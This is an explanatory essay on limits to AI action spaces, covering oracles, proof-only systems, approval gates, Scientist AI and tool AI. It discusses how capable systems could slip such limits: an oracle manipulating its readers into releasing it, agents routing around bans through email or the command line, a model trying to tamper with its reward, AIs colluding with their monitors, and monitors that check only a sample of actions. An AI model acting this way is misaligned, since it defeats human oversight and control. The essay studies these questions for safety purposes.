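# Limits on what an AI system can do: which ones constrain a capable system, and which ones developers would impose anyway

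## What an action space is, and two questions to ask of any limit on it

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI systems under human control limit the actions those systems can take. A developer might confine a system to answering questions, give it a short list of approved tools, or require a person's agreement before it acts. Such a limit is appealing because it could hold even if the system's goals turn out to be wrong. Its value depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether it blocks outcomes that a capable system could otherwise reach, where "capable" means able to find routes to a goal that its makers did not foresee. The second is whether the developer would have adopted it anyway for commercial or engineering reasons, or whether it exists only because people decided to impose it and keep it.

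### Actions and outcomes

An AI system's action space is the set of all actions it can take at a given moment. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in that field describe any acting system as part of a loop. The system observes its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings change, partly in response and partly on their own, and the system observes them again. OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Key Concepts in RL*, distinguishes the state of the world, a complete description of it, from the observation, which may leave things out.

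That set can vary with the circumstances. A standard textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as A(s), the actions available in state s, using the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. When the battery is high, it can only search or wait. The chapter writes p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A system's reachable outcomes are the states of the world that it can bring about through some sequence of the actions left to it.

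What counts as an action depends on the system; for a chess program, it is a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 squares a piece might leave, times 73 ways of leaving), most of which are illegal in any given position. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

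A chatbot's actions are pieces of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines each action as the choice of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the state as the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far. A single choice is easy to inspect, but even with the smallest of those vocabularies, a reply of 100 tokens could take roughly 10^450 forms, so nobody can list all the possible replies and strike out the bad ones.

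An agent carries out actions itself, usually many in sequence. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent's action space into two parts. One is text, which people or programs read and which does not directly change anything outside the model. The other consists of actions that either fetch information through a tool or change the environment. The model produces both in the same stream of output. A tool call is usually part of that output, set between special markers, and separate software reads it and carries it out.

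*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), which describes the training of one such agent, defines each call as a tool from a fixed list paired with its arguments. How much a system can do depends a good deal on those arguments. A system with only one tool can still have an action space about as large as the computer allows, if the tool is "run this command" and the argument can be any line of code.

Permissions narrow the space further, since the same call to open a file can succeed or fail depending on what the account making it is allowed to read or change. For a robot, the actions are physical. The Farama Foundation's *Action Space* describes a robot arm whose actions are each four numbers between −1 and 1, three for the hand's displacement and one for the gripper. If a task doesn't need the gripper, the developer can fix the fourth number to keep the fingers shut.

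People also choose the level at which they describe actions, and this affects what a limit means. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise about driving in which the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tires, or decisions about where to go. Someone who wants to enforce "Do not drive to the airport" with a steering lock has to translate a rule about destinations into a lower-level limit on how the wheel moves. An office assistant that must not "spend money" poses the same problem, because the software that runs its tool calls handles web requests and form submissions, none of which necessarily looks like spending on its own.

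### Actions, abilities and goals

Someone worried about what a system might do can limit it in three ways. They can take away actions, as an employer does by not giving a new hire a company credit card. They can limit its abilities, so that it lacks the speed, memory or knowledge to carry out a plan. Or they can shape its goals, so that it does not pursue the bad outcome.

The best-known terms in this area are capability control and motivation selection, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* summarizes them as restricting what an AI can do and restricting what it wants to do. Motivation selection corresponds to shaping goals. *Superintelligence 14*, from an online reading group on the book, lists four varieties of it: writing values or rules into the system; giving it goals that concern only a small part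 of the world, as with an oracle, an AI system confined to answering questions; specifying a procedure for working out the right values; and starting from a mind with good motives and making it smarter.

Capability control mixes limits on actions with limits on abilities. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, lists Bostrom's four methods as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. A summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, helps sort them by dividing a typical AI system into a sensor that takes in information, a processor, and an actuator through which it acts. Boxing reduces the system's contact with the world by restricting the sensor and the actuator, so limits on actions belong under boxing. Stunting limits the system's abilities by restricting the processor, through slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.

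The other two methods fit less well. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, and IEET finds that they seem to overlap with motivation selection. Tripwires are tests that shut the system down if it crosses some threshold, but they don't remove any of its available actions before then. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* puts methods for catching bad behavior in a separate category from capability control and motivational control. A limit on the action space is therefore only one kind of capability control, and someone who criticizes or defends capability control in general may mean another kind.

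The actions available to a system determine which routes to an outcome exist. Whether the system looks for those routes depends on its goals, and whether it finds them depends on its abilities. Identical permissions can therefore prevent very different behavior in two different systems.

### Binding and slack, unprompted and deliberate

A limit replaces the action set A(s) with a smaller set A′(s). This may shrink the set of outcomes the system can reach or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. A limit is binding if it removes outcomes the system could otherwise reach and might seek. It is slack if the system can still reach the same outcomes by another route, or if the limit forbids only what the system would never do.

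The can-collecting robot can't choose to recharge when its battery is high, but this limit doesn't constrain it by either test. Recharging would waste time, so a robot built to collect as many cans as possible would never choose it. Recharging would also leave the battery high, and the robot can get the same result by waiting.

Slack limits are more troubling when the system does have a use for the other route. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that is barred from taking a certain action but can send email, so it persuades someone other than its user to take the action. The paper suggests restricting more actions, by confining the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. It also predicts that hard-coded restrictions will become less effective as systems get better at pursuing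 goals, especially where training has not taught a system to respect them. If that is right, a limit that binds one model may be slack for its successor, even if the limit stays the same.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to tell whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. One has to check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change those permissions, then whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may change them, and so on. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement, because to prove that a system prevents all unauthorized use, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Similarly, one working route around a limit on AI is enough to prove the limit slack, but proving that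 it binds requires ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of.

A limit can also bind only partly, leaving an outcome possible but slow, expensive or unlikely. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much a system can still do under such a limit.

Whether a limit is unprompted or deliberate depends on the developer. An unprompted limit is one the developer would adopt without outside pressure or concern about loss of control, because it has no drawback or improves the product. AlphaZero's mask on illegal moves is an example, since a program that breaks the rules is not playing chess. A deliberate limit has a drawback for the developer, such as added expense, lower speed or reduced usefulness, so it exists only because people decide to impose and keep it. Shavit and colleagues warn that the safety gained from restricting an agent has to be weighed against what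 the agent can no longer do for its user. A limit's classification can change over time. Leaving a web browser out of a chatbot has no drawback while no customer wants one, but it becomes a considerable disadvantage once rival products have it.

Neither question settles the other, so there are four combinations:

| | Unprompted | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | A shop's assistant can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in. | A person must check every payment before an assistant can make it. |
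| **Slack** | A can-collecting robot has no "recharge" option while its battery is high. | An office bans its assistant's web browser, but the assistant can fetch the same pages from a command line. |

The shop would restrict its assistant even if it had never considered AI risk, because customers would leave if strangers could read their orders. The restriction still prevents the assistant from accessing any other customer's records, as long as the assistant has no other way into the database. The office's ban makes its assistant more awkward to use, but the assistant can still reach every page.

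When critics call a limit trivial, they may mean that the developer gives up nothing by adopting it, or that it excludes nothing that matters. The shop's restriction is trivial only in the first sense, and the browser ban only in the second. So we can't conclude that a limit achieves nothing because every company already has it, or that it must protect someone because it is painful to adopt.

### Enforced limits, least privilege and approval gates

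A developer can tell a model not to use a tool, or can make the tool unavailable. Only the second is an enforced limit, meaning one that software, hardware or people outside the model apply. When a model writes a tool call, a separate program reads it before anything happens. If that program refuses all calls to the payment tool, no payment goes out through that tool, whatever the model writes. If the only barrier is an instruction in the prompt, the action is still available, and the limit holds only if the model complies. An instruction is therefore closer to shaping the model's goals than to shrinking its action space. The same is true of a restriction trained into the model, since nothing outside the model applies it.

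Saltzer and Schroeder drew much the same line for human users. A computer can enforce rules about who may do what, or an organization can rely on a code of ethics or on a printed "Top Secret" label backed by penalties. They did not count features that only prevent mistakes as protection, because such features do not stop a determined user. But enforcing a limit does not make it binding. Even if software enforces the office's browser ban perfectly, the system can still fetch the pages from the command line.

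Least privilege is the security rule that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The wording is Saltzer and Schroeder's, as quoted in a paper for GIAC, a security certification body. The rule's main purpose was to reduce the damage from accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate divided authority with an airline, where a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights that agent handles. The airline may want to keep the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

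Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with the rule that access should be denied by default, so that a program can do nothing until someone allows it. For an AI agent, this means listing the tools it may use rather than the ones it may not. A list of banned tools fails to prevent an unwanted outcome as soon as its author overlooks a route to it. Leaving a tool off an approved list usually just stops the agent from doing something harmless, which users notice and report. An approved list can still fail if the tools on it, alone or in combination, can produce the unwanted outcome.

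Least privilege removes only what the task does not need, so it often has little downside for the developer beyond the work of setting it up. For the same reason, it does not protect against dangers from the abilities the task does need. For example, an assistant that pays invoices must be able to send money, and it could send it to the wrong person.

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or a separate program permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes an early version called a "prescript". This is a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. Shavit and colleagues suggest that users authorize decisions such as large, irreversible financial transactions. They also suggest time-outs, which halt an agent at intervals until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. They think it may be wiser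 to prohibit some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons.

Unlike a bar, a gate allows an outcome if the approver consents, so it binds only against outcomes that the approver would recognize and refuse. Shavit and colleagues warn that approvers may lack the context to understand a request, or the time to consider it when they have many to review. They ask whether minimum review times might keep people from approving requests without considering them. If the approver agrees to everything, the payment check in the table becomes a slack limit but costs nearly as much to run as before.

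## Arguments over whether a narrow set of actions can hold a system smarter than its makers

A request is harder to judge when the system making it is smarter than the approver. One response is to leave the system so few actions that there is little to judge. Some researchers expect a system far beyond human ability to get around this restriction using whatever actions it has left. Others think a narrow enough set would contain it, whatever its goals.

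### What confinement to answers removes, and what it leaves

The best-known design of this kind is the oracle, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute analyzed in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. His oracle may be far more intelligent than people, but it has no physical manipulators, and people communicate with it only through text.

Confinement rules out every plan that the system would have to carry out with its own equipment. Armstrong thinks that a system with access to factories would have a huge number of ways to escape, and he considers removing them a definite achievement. He also trusts crude barriers more than sophisticated ones, because an oracle might conceivably defeat an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

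People still read the oracle's answers and can act on them. Armstrong worries most that an oracle could manipulate its readers into giving it more power. He doesn't think their good intentions would protect them, since the oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease. It could also supply useful technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Even without deception, people may not dare to switch it off if an economy comes to depend on its answers.

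His evidence for manipulation comes from role-plays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who played a confined AI and tried to talk other people into releasing it, though each would get $10 for refusing. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, and the players knew nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. A real gatekeeper would have much more reason to refuse, but would also face a more persuasive system.

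Confining a system to answering questions therefore guards against outcomes it would have to cause directly, but not against those a reader would bring about for it. Armstrong concludes that nobody should consider a superintelligent system safe merely because it is boxed, yet he calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI. These claims are compatible because the second is only a comparison, and taking actions away from a system can't make new outcomes available to it. But this assumes that nothing else changes. A laboratory that trusts its box might run a more powerful system than it otherwise would, or rely more heavily on the answers, and people could end up worse off.

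Armstrong also argues that a safe oracle is easier to design than a safe autonomous AI. An AI that acts on its own would need most of its makers' values, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would each choose different ones. They could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong compares the two tasks by Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that fully specifies something. A full set of human values would need a much longer program than the two requirements for an oracle, though he cautions against taking the measure too literally. Accuracy is also less simple than it looks, because accurate answers can still steer people through what they include and leave out.

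Developers could combine a box with other precautions. They could restrict the answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at persuasion, or reset the system after each run to disrupt long-term plans. Armstrong also suggests asking only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, then exhaustively checking a random sample of the answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the checkers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but the test would probably miss a rare and decisive lie, because a system that lied once in a million answers would pass it 99.9% of the time.

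### Why some conditions exclude more bad plans than others

Developers can also add conditions that a system's plans must meet. In *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, Armstrong compares two such conditions for an AI asked to cure cancer, which could technically satisfy the request by killing everyone. Adding "ensure nobody complains about your plans in 100 years" barely helps, because dead people can't complain. "Make sure human hearts continue to beat" excludes far more plans, since there are few ways to kill everyone and keep their hearts beating. Armstrong acknowledges that this condition isn't sufficient either, because a person's body can be kept alive after their mind is gone.

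The first condition concerns a sign of harm, which many harmful plans would remove along with the people. Most plans that kill people would also violate the second condition, because it concerns something people need to live.

Armstrong wanted a general method for making a system follow the spirit of a restriction and not just the letter. He gives the example of a child who has to play quietly and knows that a parent will look in at midnight. The child can play quietly all evening, or be noisy until 23:59, stay silent for two minutes and start again. An observer could use the second pattern to work out when the parent was coming, but not the first, which would still make sense if the parent never came.

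Armstrong turned this into a three-part test. The system must satisfy the restriction, it must behave in much the same way if the restriction is absent or slightly different, and an observer must find it very hard to deduce the restriction from the system's behavior. He applied the test to an AI that designs another AI's goal, because he thought a smart system could get around limits that applied only to its behavior.

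He later added that the method doesn't seem to work as stated. Suppose the restriction is that all paperclips must contain gold. One system might aim for paperclips of a certain commercial value and use gold because it is the best material for that. Another might leave its iron unpurified, so that a few atoms of gold remain. Both seem to be valid readings, and they could lead to very different behavior. The comparison between the two cancer conditions still holds, but a developer has to imagine the bad plans before choosing the better condition, which is hardest when the system is smarter than the developer.

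### A system that may output only proofs

A developer could avoid having to imagine the bad plans by severely restricting what the system can output. *Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes an extreme case in which people give the system a theorem and it may output only a formal proof of that theorem. A formal proof, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, generally by computer because there are so many steps. In the thought experiment, a simple checking program in a sealed environment outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof so that nobody ever reads anything the system wrote.

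The limit binds because, according to *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, the system can output only information that the question already determines, or nothing. If the theorem has no proof, nothing the system writes can make a correctly working checker output a 1. If the theorem has a proof, the system can supply one or withhold it, so it has one yes-or-no choice for each provable theorem. An ordinary reply of 100 tokens has roughly 10^450 possible forms, which gives a system as much choice as about 1,500 provable theorems.

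*Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that no system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. Developers don't have to foresee its strategies, because the rules of logic exclude every false proof.

Yudkowsky and alexei accept that a proof-only system might be containable, but object that it may not be useful for anything that matters. They write that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. They add that humanity can't solve the problem by restricting itself to proof-only systems, because it lacks the coordination to keep everyone from building other kinds.

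*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* offers a partial reply by extending the design to all yes-or-no questions in the class NP. A computer can quickly confirm a "yes" to any of these questions if given the right evidence. For example, if the question is whether a school can fit all its classes into its rooms, the evidence is a working timetable, which a program can check in moments even if finding it took years.

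The school would presumably want to see the timetable, but then the system could choose which one to show. If a million timetables work, the choice among them amounts to about 20 yes-or-no decisions. A proof gives the system even more freedom, because a theorem has infinitely many proofs. The checker has to discard the timetable or proof to keep the channel narrow, but that is often what people want.

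### What the proofs of 2026 show about that objection

AI systems produced many computer-checkable proofs in 2026, which makes it possible to test how useful the proof-only system would be. In August, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. The solutions came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematics. In September, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own Lean proof, noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this was the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize.

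In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it within about a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

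Nobody had confined these systems in the way the thought experiment describes. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Riemann proof came out of months of expert-guided work with Claude, and Alpöge published all of the code. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish two meanings of "oracle": a module that people query for one kind of task, and a superintelligent system that only answers questions. People used the 2026 systems as oracles only in the first sense.

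If Claude had been behind a one-bit checker, its proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have come out as a single 1. That would still have been valuable, because mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and the 1 would have established all their conclusions. But they would have learned nothing about why the hypothesis is true. Even the full code is hard to learn from. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a readable guide drafted with the help of three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and still assumes thirteen hypotheses. Mathematicians would have learned nothing new from a 1 for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. So the proof-only system is more useful than its critics suggested, but mostly for important questions that someone has already stated precisely. The developer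 would also give up a lot by discarding the proofs, which makes this a deliberate limit.

The same events tested some of the assumptions that make the limit binding, including the assumption that checking a proof takes little computation. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Still, dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof in about a day, so checking a proof still takes far less work than discovering one.

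The checker also has to be correct and safe to run. Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against this by running several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein got the same result with another combination. Buzzard also compiled the Fermat code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files. A checker that runs code from an untrusted system needs the sealed environment that Yudkowsky and alexei imagined.

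The third assumption is that people know what they asked. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Other statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. The formal statement of that theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them. If an AI system writes the definitions, it helps determine the question, and the answer is no longer fixed by something that people chose.

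This last problem matters most if the proofs are supposed to help prevent a catastrophe. *Provably safe systems* calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. Developers might refuse to run a program until someone proves that it can't do certain things. But a proof about a program establishes only its formal statement. Unlike the false version of Fermat's theorem, a safety requirement with a missing condition could have a valid proof and still permit the catastrophe. The coordination objection also still applies, because Claude is a general-purpose system that writes proofs among many other things.

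### Actions a system would never choose

In *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces*, David Spies disputes the assumption, made in most arguments about confinement, that a smart enough system will notice and use any route its actions leave open. He asks why AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, never arranges its stones to spell out a death threat, which would take only ordinary moves and might frighten its opponent into resigning. Spies argues that neither unlimited computing power nor a larger board would make AlphaGo try this, because its model of the game doesn't include human psychology.

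Spies applies the same reasoning to an oracle that picks stocks and can fetch pages from Wikipedia. Some request might be able to exploit a flaw in the website, but an oracle whose training never represented such flaws wouldn't look for one. He also thinks that a system will try to affect the outside world only if its training rewarded it for doing so from the start. By this argument, a ban on such requests wouldn't constrain the system, since it would never make them.

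The conclusion depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Spies himself notes that Go might become easier for a program with an accurate model of its opponent's brain. The program could quickly check whether a strategy wins by running the brain model, which puts the problem in NP, while ordinary Go is in a class that computer scientists believe is harder. So if a system understood its opponent, the threat might be easier to find than a good move.

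Spies's point about missing knowledge doesn't carry over from AlphaGo, which was trained only on Go, to language models. They learn from text in which people threaten, flatter and negotiate with each other and explain how software fails, and a model has to learn something about how these things work to predict that text well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI could learn persuasion, deception and programming from human behavior.

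His point about incentives carries over in part. Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text doesn't pursue goals. But developers usually then train it with human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. That makes the reward depend on the reader's reaction, whereas AlphaGo's did not depend on its opponent's. Similarly, an agent trained with real tools is rewarded for whatever its tool calls achieve, even by means nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer that saw one of its models try and fail to tamper with its own reward. One case doesn't show how common this is, but a model that makes such an attempt has clearly learned to represent something beyond its assigned task.

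Developers could deliberately build systems that, like AlphaGo, know little outside their task. Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow agents, which learn from limited data for a single task, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. The developer can also restrict their actions to that domain. A driving system can still hurt people, but if it knows nothing about finance or persuasion, it has few ways to use its steering in a wider plan. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but they still see some risk and warn that several narrow systems might collude.

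### When a system's motives would stop mattering

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers more general systems in the seventh essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks power in ways that people haven't authorized. In his framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better, by its own standards, than its best cooperative one. Developers can therefore try to change its motives or its options. If none of its options had a real chance of leading to a takeover, its motives wouldn't matter for that risk, although they would still affect whether it did its job well.

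To contain a system smarter than they are, developers would need to find and block every dangerous option in advance, or catch the system while it was pursuing one. Carlsmith worries mainly that advanced AIs could use strategies that defeat both approaches. Nobody would have blocked the strategies that people could never have thought of, though people could still stop these if they recognized them in progress. The worst case is a strategy that people can't recognize even while watching it.

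Oversight may also be too expensive to apply to everything a system does. If reviewers check a random 10% of its actions and a dangerous plan takes 50 of them, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 0.5%. If the plan takes only three, the chance that they miss it rises to 73%. Reviewers may also be too slow and discover a problem only after the damage is done. Carlsmith considers cost and delay less fundamental than strategies that reviewers cannot recognize, because developers can put more computing power into automated review.

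Carlsmith thinks a well-designed environment could in principle hold even a superintelligent system, but he expects that building one would take superhuman help. That help could come from AIs that developers have good reason to trust, perhaps weaker ones working together. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on AIs that might also be scheming, since they could collude with the system they were supposed to watch, possibly in ways that people couldn't recognize.

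He therefore sees limits on options as most promising for systems short of superintelligence. Such systems might be useful enough to advance safety research but too weak to get past the limits, and developers could use them to prepare for stronger systems. He thinks even an imperfect limit could change what a superintelligent system chooses to do, because a takeover that is difficult and likely to fail is less tempting than an easy one.

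Carlsmith's argument is weaker against the proof-only system, where developers don't need to imagine any strategies because logic restricts what each answer can be. It becomes stronger as a system gets more ways to affect the world, which it usually needs to be useful. A developer who isolates a system, and can show that it couldn't cause a catastrophe through the few monitored channels that remain, has a strong case for its safety. But most intellectual work involves looking things up, running programs or dealing with other people, so an isolated system can do little of it. Every channel the developer reopens makes the safety case harder to maintain. Testers have some advantages over a moderately capable system, since they know about safeguards that it doesn't and can try one attack after another. They can't rely on those advantages once the system can make plans that would never occur to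 them.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which might provide the trustworthy help that Carlsmith is looking for. It is meant to understand the world without acting on it. It consists of a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine outputs only the probability that Y is correct.

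That probability is an average over all the theories θ that might explain the data D, weighted by how plausible each one is:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(θ | D) × P(Y | X, θ)

A theory gets more weight if it predicted the data well, and exponentially less as its description gets longer. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the system should report 45%. An ordinary neural network might fit only the second theory and report that the action is safe.

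Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, their term for its scope to act, to pose the dangers they describe. They think removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals and almost no affordances. Since each question has only one correct probability, a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people.

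The proof-only system and Scientist AI are both meant to have no freedom in what they output. A separate program rejects the proof-only system's wrong answers, but no program can confirm that Scientist AI is correct when it gives a 3% probability that a new drug is toxic. Software can enforce a limit that makes Scientist AI output a number, but only training can make that number correct. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, although they expect it to get closer as computing power increases.

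Even correct probabilities can change the world if people act on them, as when a published election forecast affects the election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. The limit would still apply to the model, but not to the combined system. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, and they think laws and treaties are necessary too.

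When Bengio and colleagues published the proposal in February 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialized subjects, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The group planned to start more modestly, by adapting an existing model to estimate the harm an agent's proposed actions might cause. Software would block any action whose risk exceeded a threshold. This would be an approval gate whose approver doesn't get tired or rush. The group adds that the approver must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could get around it too easily. Guarding a superhuman agent this way would therefore require building a superhuman Scientist AI first.

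## Arguments over which limits developers adopt unprompted, and which would count as solving control

A limit that could constrain a capable system protects people only if developers adopt it and keep it. Some researchers expect most developers to do so unprompted, because good engineers already build software that gives advice or does one narrow job. Others expect competition to reward whoever drops the limit first. Researchers also disagree about how much a limit must achieve to count as solving the problem of control.

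### Tool AI as the normal form of software

Karnofsky (2012) gave an early version of the optimistic case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that wanted the first superintelligent AI to have safe goals. He objected that its members took for granted that such an AI would be an agent, when it could instead be a tool AI, which computes and displays options and leaves every action to people.

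His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky broke such a program into two steps. It first calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a data set. Then it either reports that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, or carries it out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top answers with their scores. He concluded that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can match or exceed people across a wide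 range of tasks.

People confine an oracle AI because they fear it has goals of its own. Karnofsky thought a tool AI would have no such goals, so it wouldn't need to be confined. Google Maps, for example, has no reason to trick a driver because it isn't trying to achieve anything through the driver's choices.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, from the institute's side, classed tool AIs as a kind of planning oracle, which again raises the question of what their plans lead people to do. *Tools want to become agents* describes one possibility, in which people ask a tool AI for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool only has to answer the question well to recommend this and, despite the title, doesn't need to want to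 act. The users can still refuse, but they would be rejecting the plan the tool ranked first.

The separation between the two steps also makes the limit easy to undo. A programmer who can replace "execute" with "report" can reverse the change, and users could connect a tool AI to software that acts on its reports, as they could with Scientist AI. Karnofsky expected developers to relax the limit somewhat. If a tool AI needed more data, it could recommend how to collect it, and developers could stop reviewing certain kinds of recommendation once those clearly worked as intended. Each change might be sensible, but a developer who kept making them would end up with an agent.

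He also considered the objection that people would launch agents to gain power before rival teams did, and answered that security measures should stop them. So he expected developers to choose tools unprompted in ordinary circumstances, but he relied on a deliberate limit if teams were racing.

### Narrow services and the cost of unneeded abilities

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that ordinary engineering would narrow the abilities of AI systems as well as their actions. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. Some would translate text or design machines, and others would develop new services. He thought such a collection could do everything people wanted from a single superintelligent agent, so developers would gain little by building one.

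Drexler argued that stronger optimization makes a system less dangerous when its task is bounded, contrary to what writers on AI risk had often assumed. He reasoned that engineers who optimize a machine for one job remove whatever the job doesn't need. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. In Drexler's words, "Because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization." The same pressure works against hidden scheming, because a component that used computing time to plan a world takeover would lose out to one that used it all on the task.

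This requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that developers count both resource use and unwanted side effects as costs. Drexler called these natural conditions for AI services. That is plausible for computing power, which developers pay for, but a side effect that harms strangers may cost the developer nothing. He added that developers could narrow a system further by weighting computing costs more heavily than the market does. Developers would narrow systems unprompted at market prices, but any extra narrowing would be deliberate, because it gives up performance that customers would have paid for.

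Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already described how to build narrow systems on purpose. Developers would compress a powerful learning system into the smallest program that could still learn, which would remove facts about the world, such as vocabulary, that it could relearn. They would then teach each copy a single field and give it a fixed interface that accepts task descriptions and returns results in a specialized form, such as equations or engineering specifications. A system that has never encountered human language can't write persuasive text, and an interface that carries only equations would make such text hard to send. But Drexler warned that people could combine safe components into a risky system.

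Developers have since mostly done the opposite, training one general model on text about nearly everything and adapting it to many jobs. Drexler's argument from cost gives them little reason to remove abilities from such a model, because almost every ability is useful to some customer and the developer pays for the main training only once. He partly anticipated this, accepting that broad knowledge of the world could improve a translation system, and he argued that a system could have such knowledge and still stick to its task. But such a system is also able to do other things, so training or permissions have to keep it on task.

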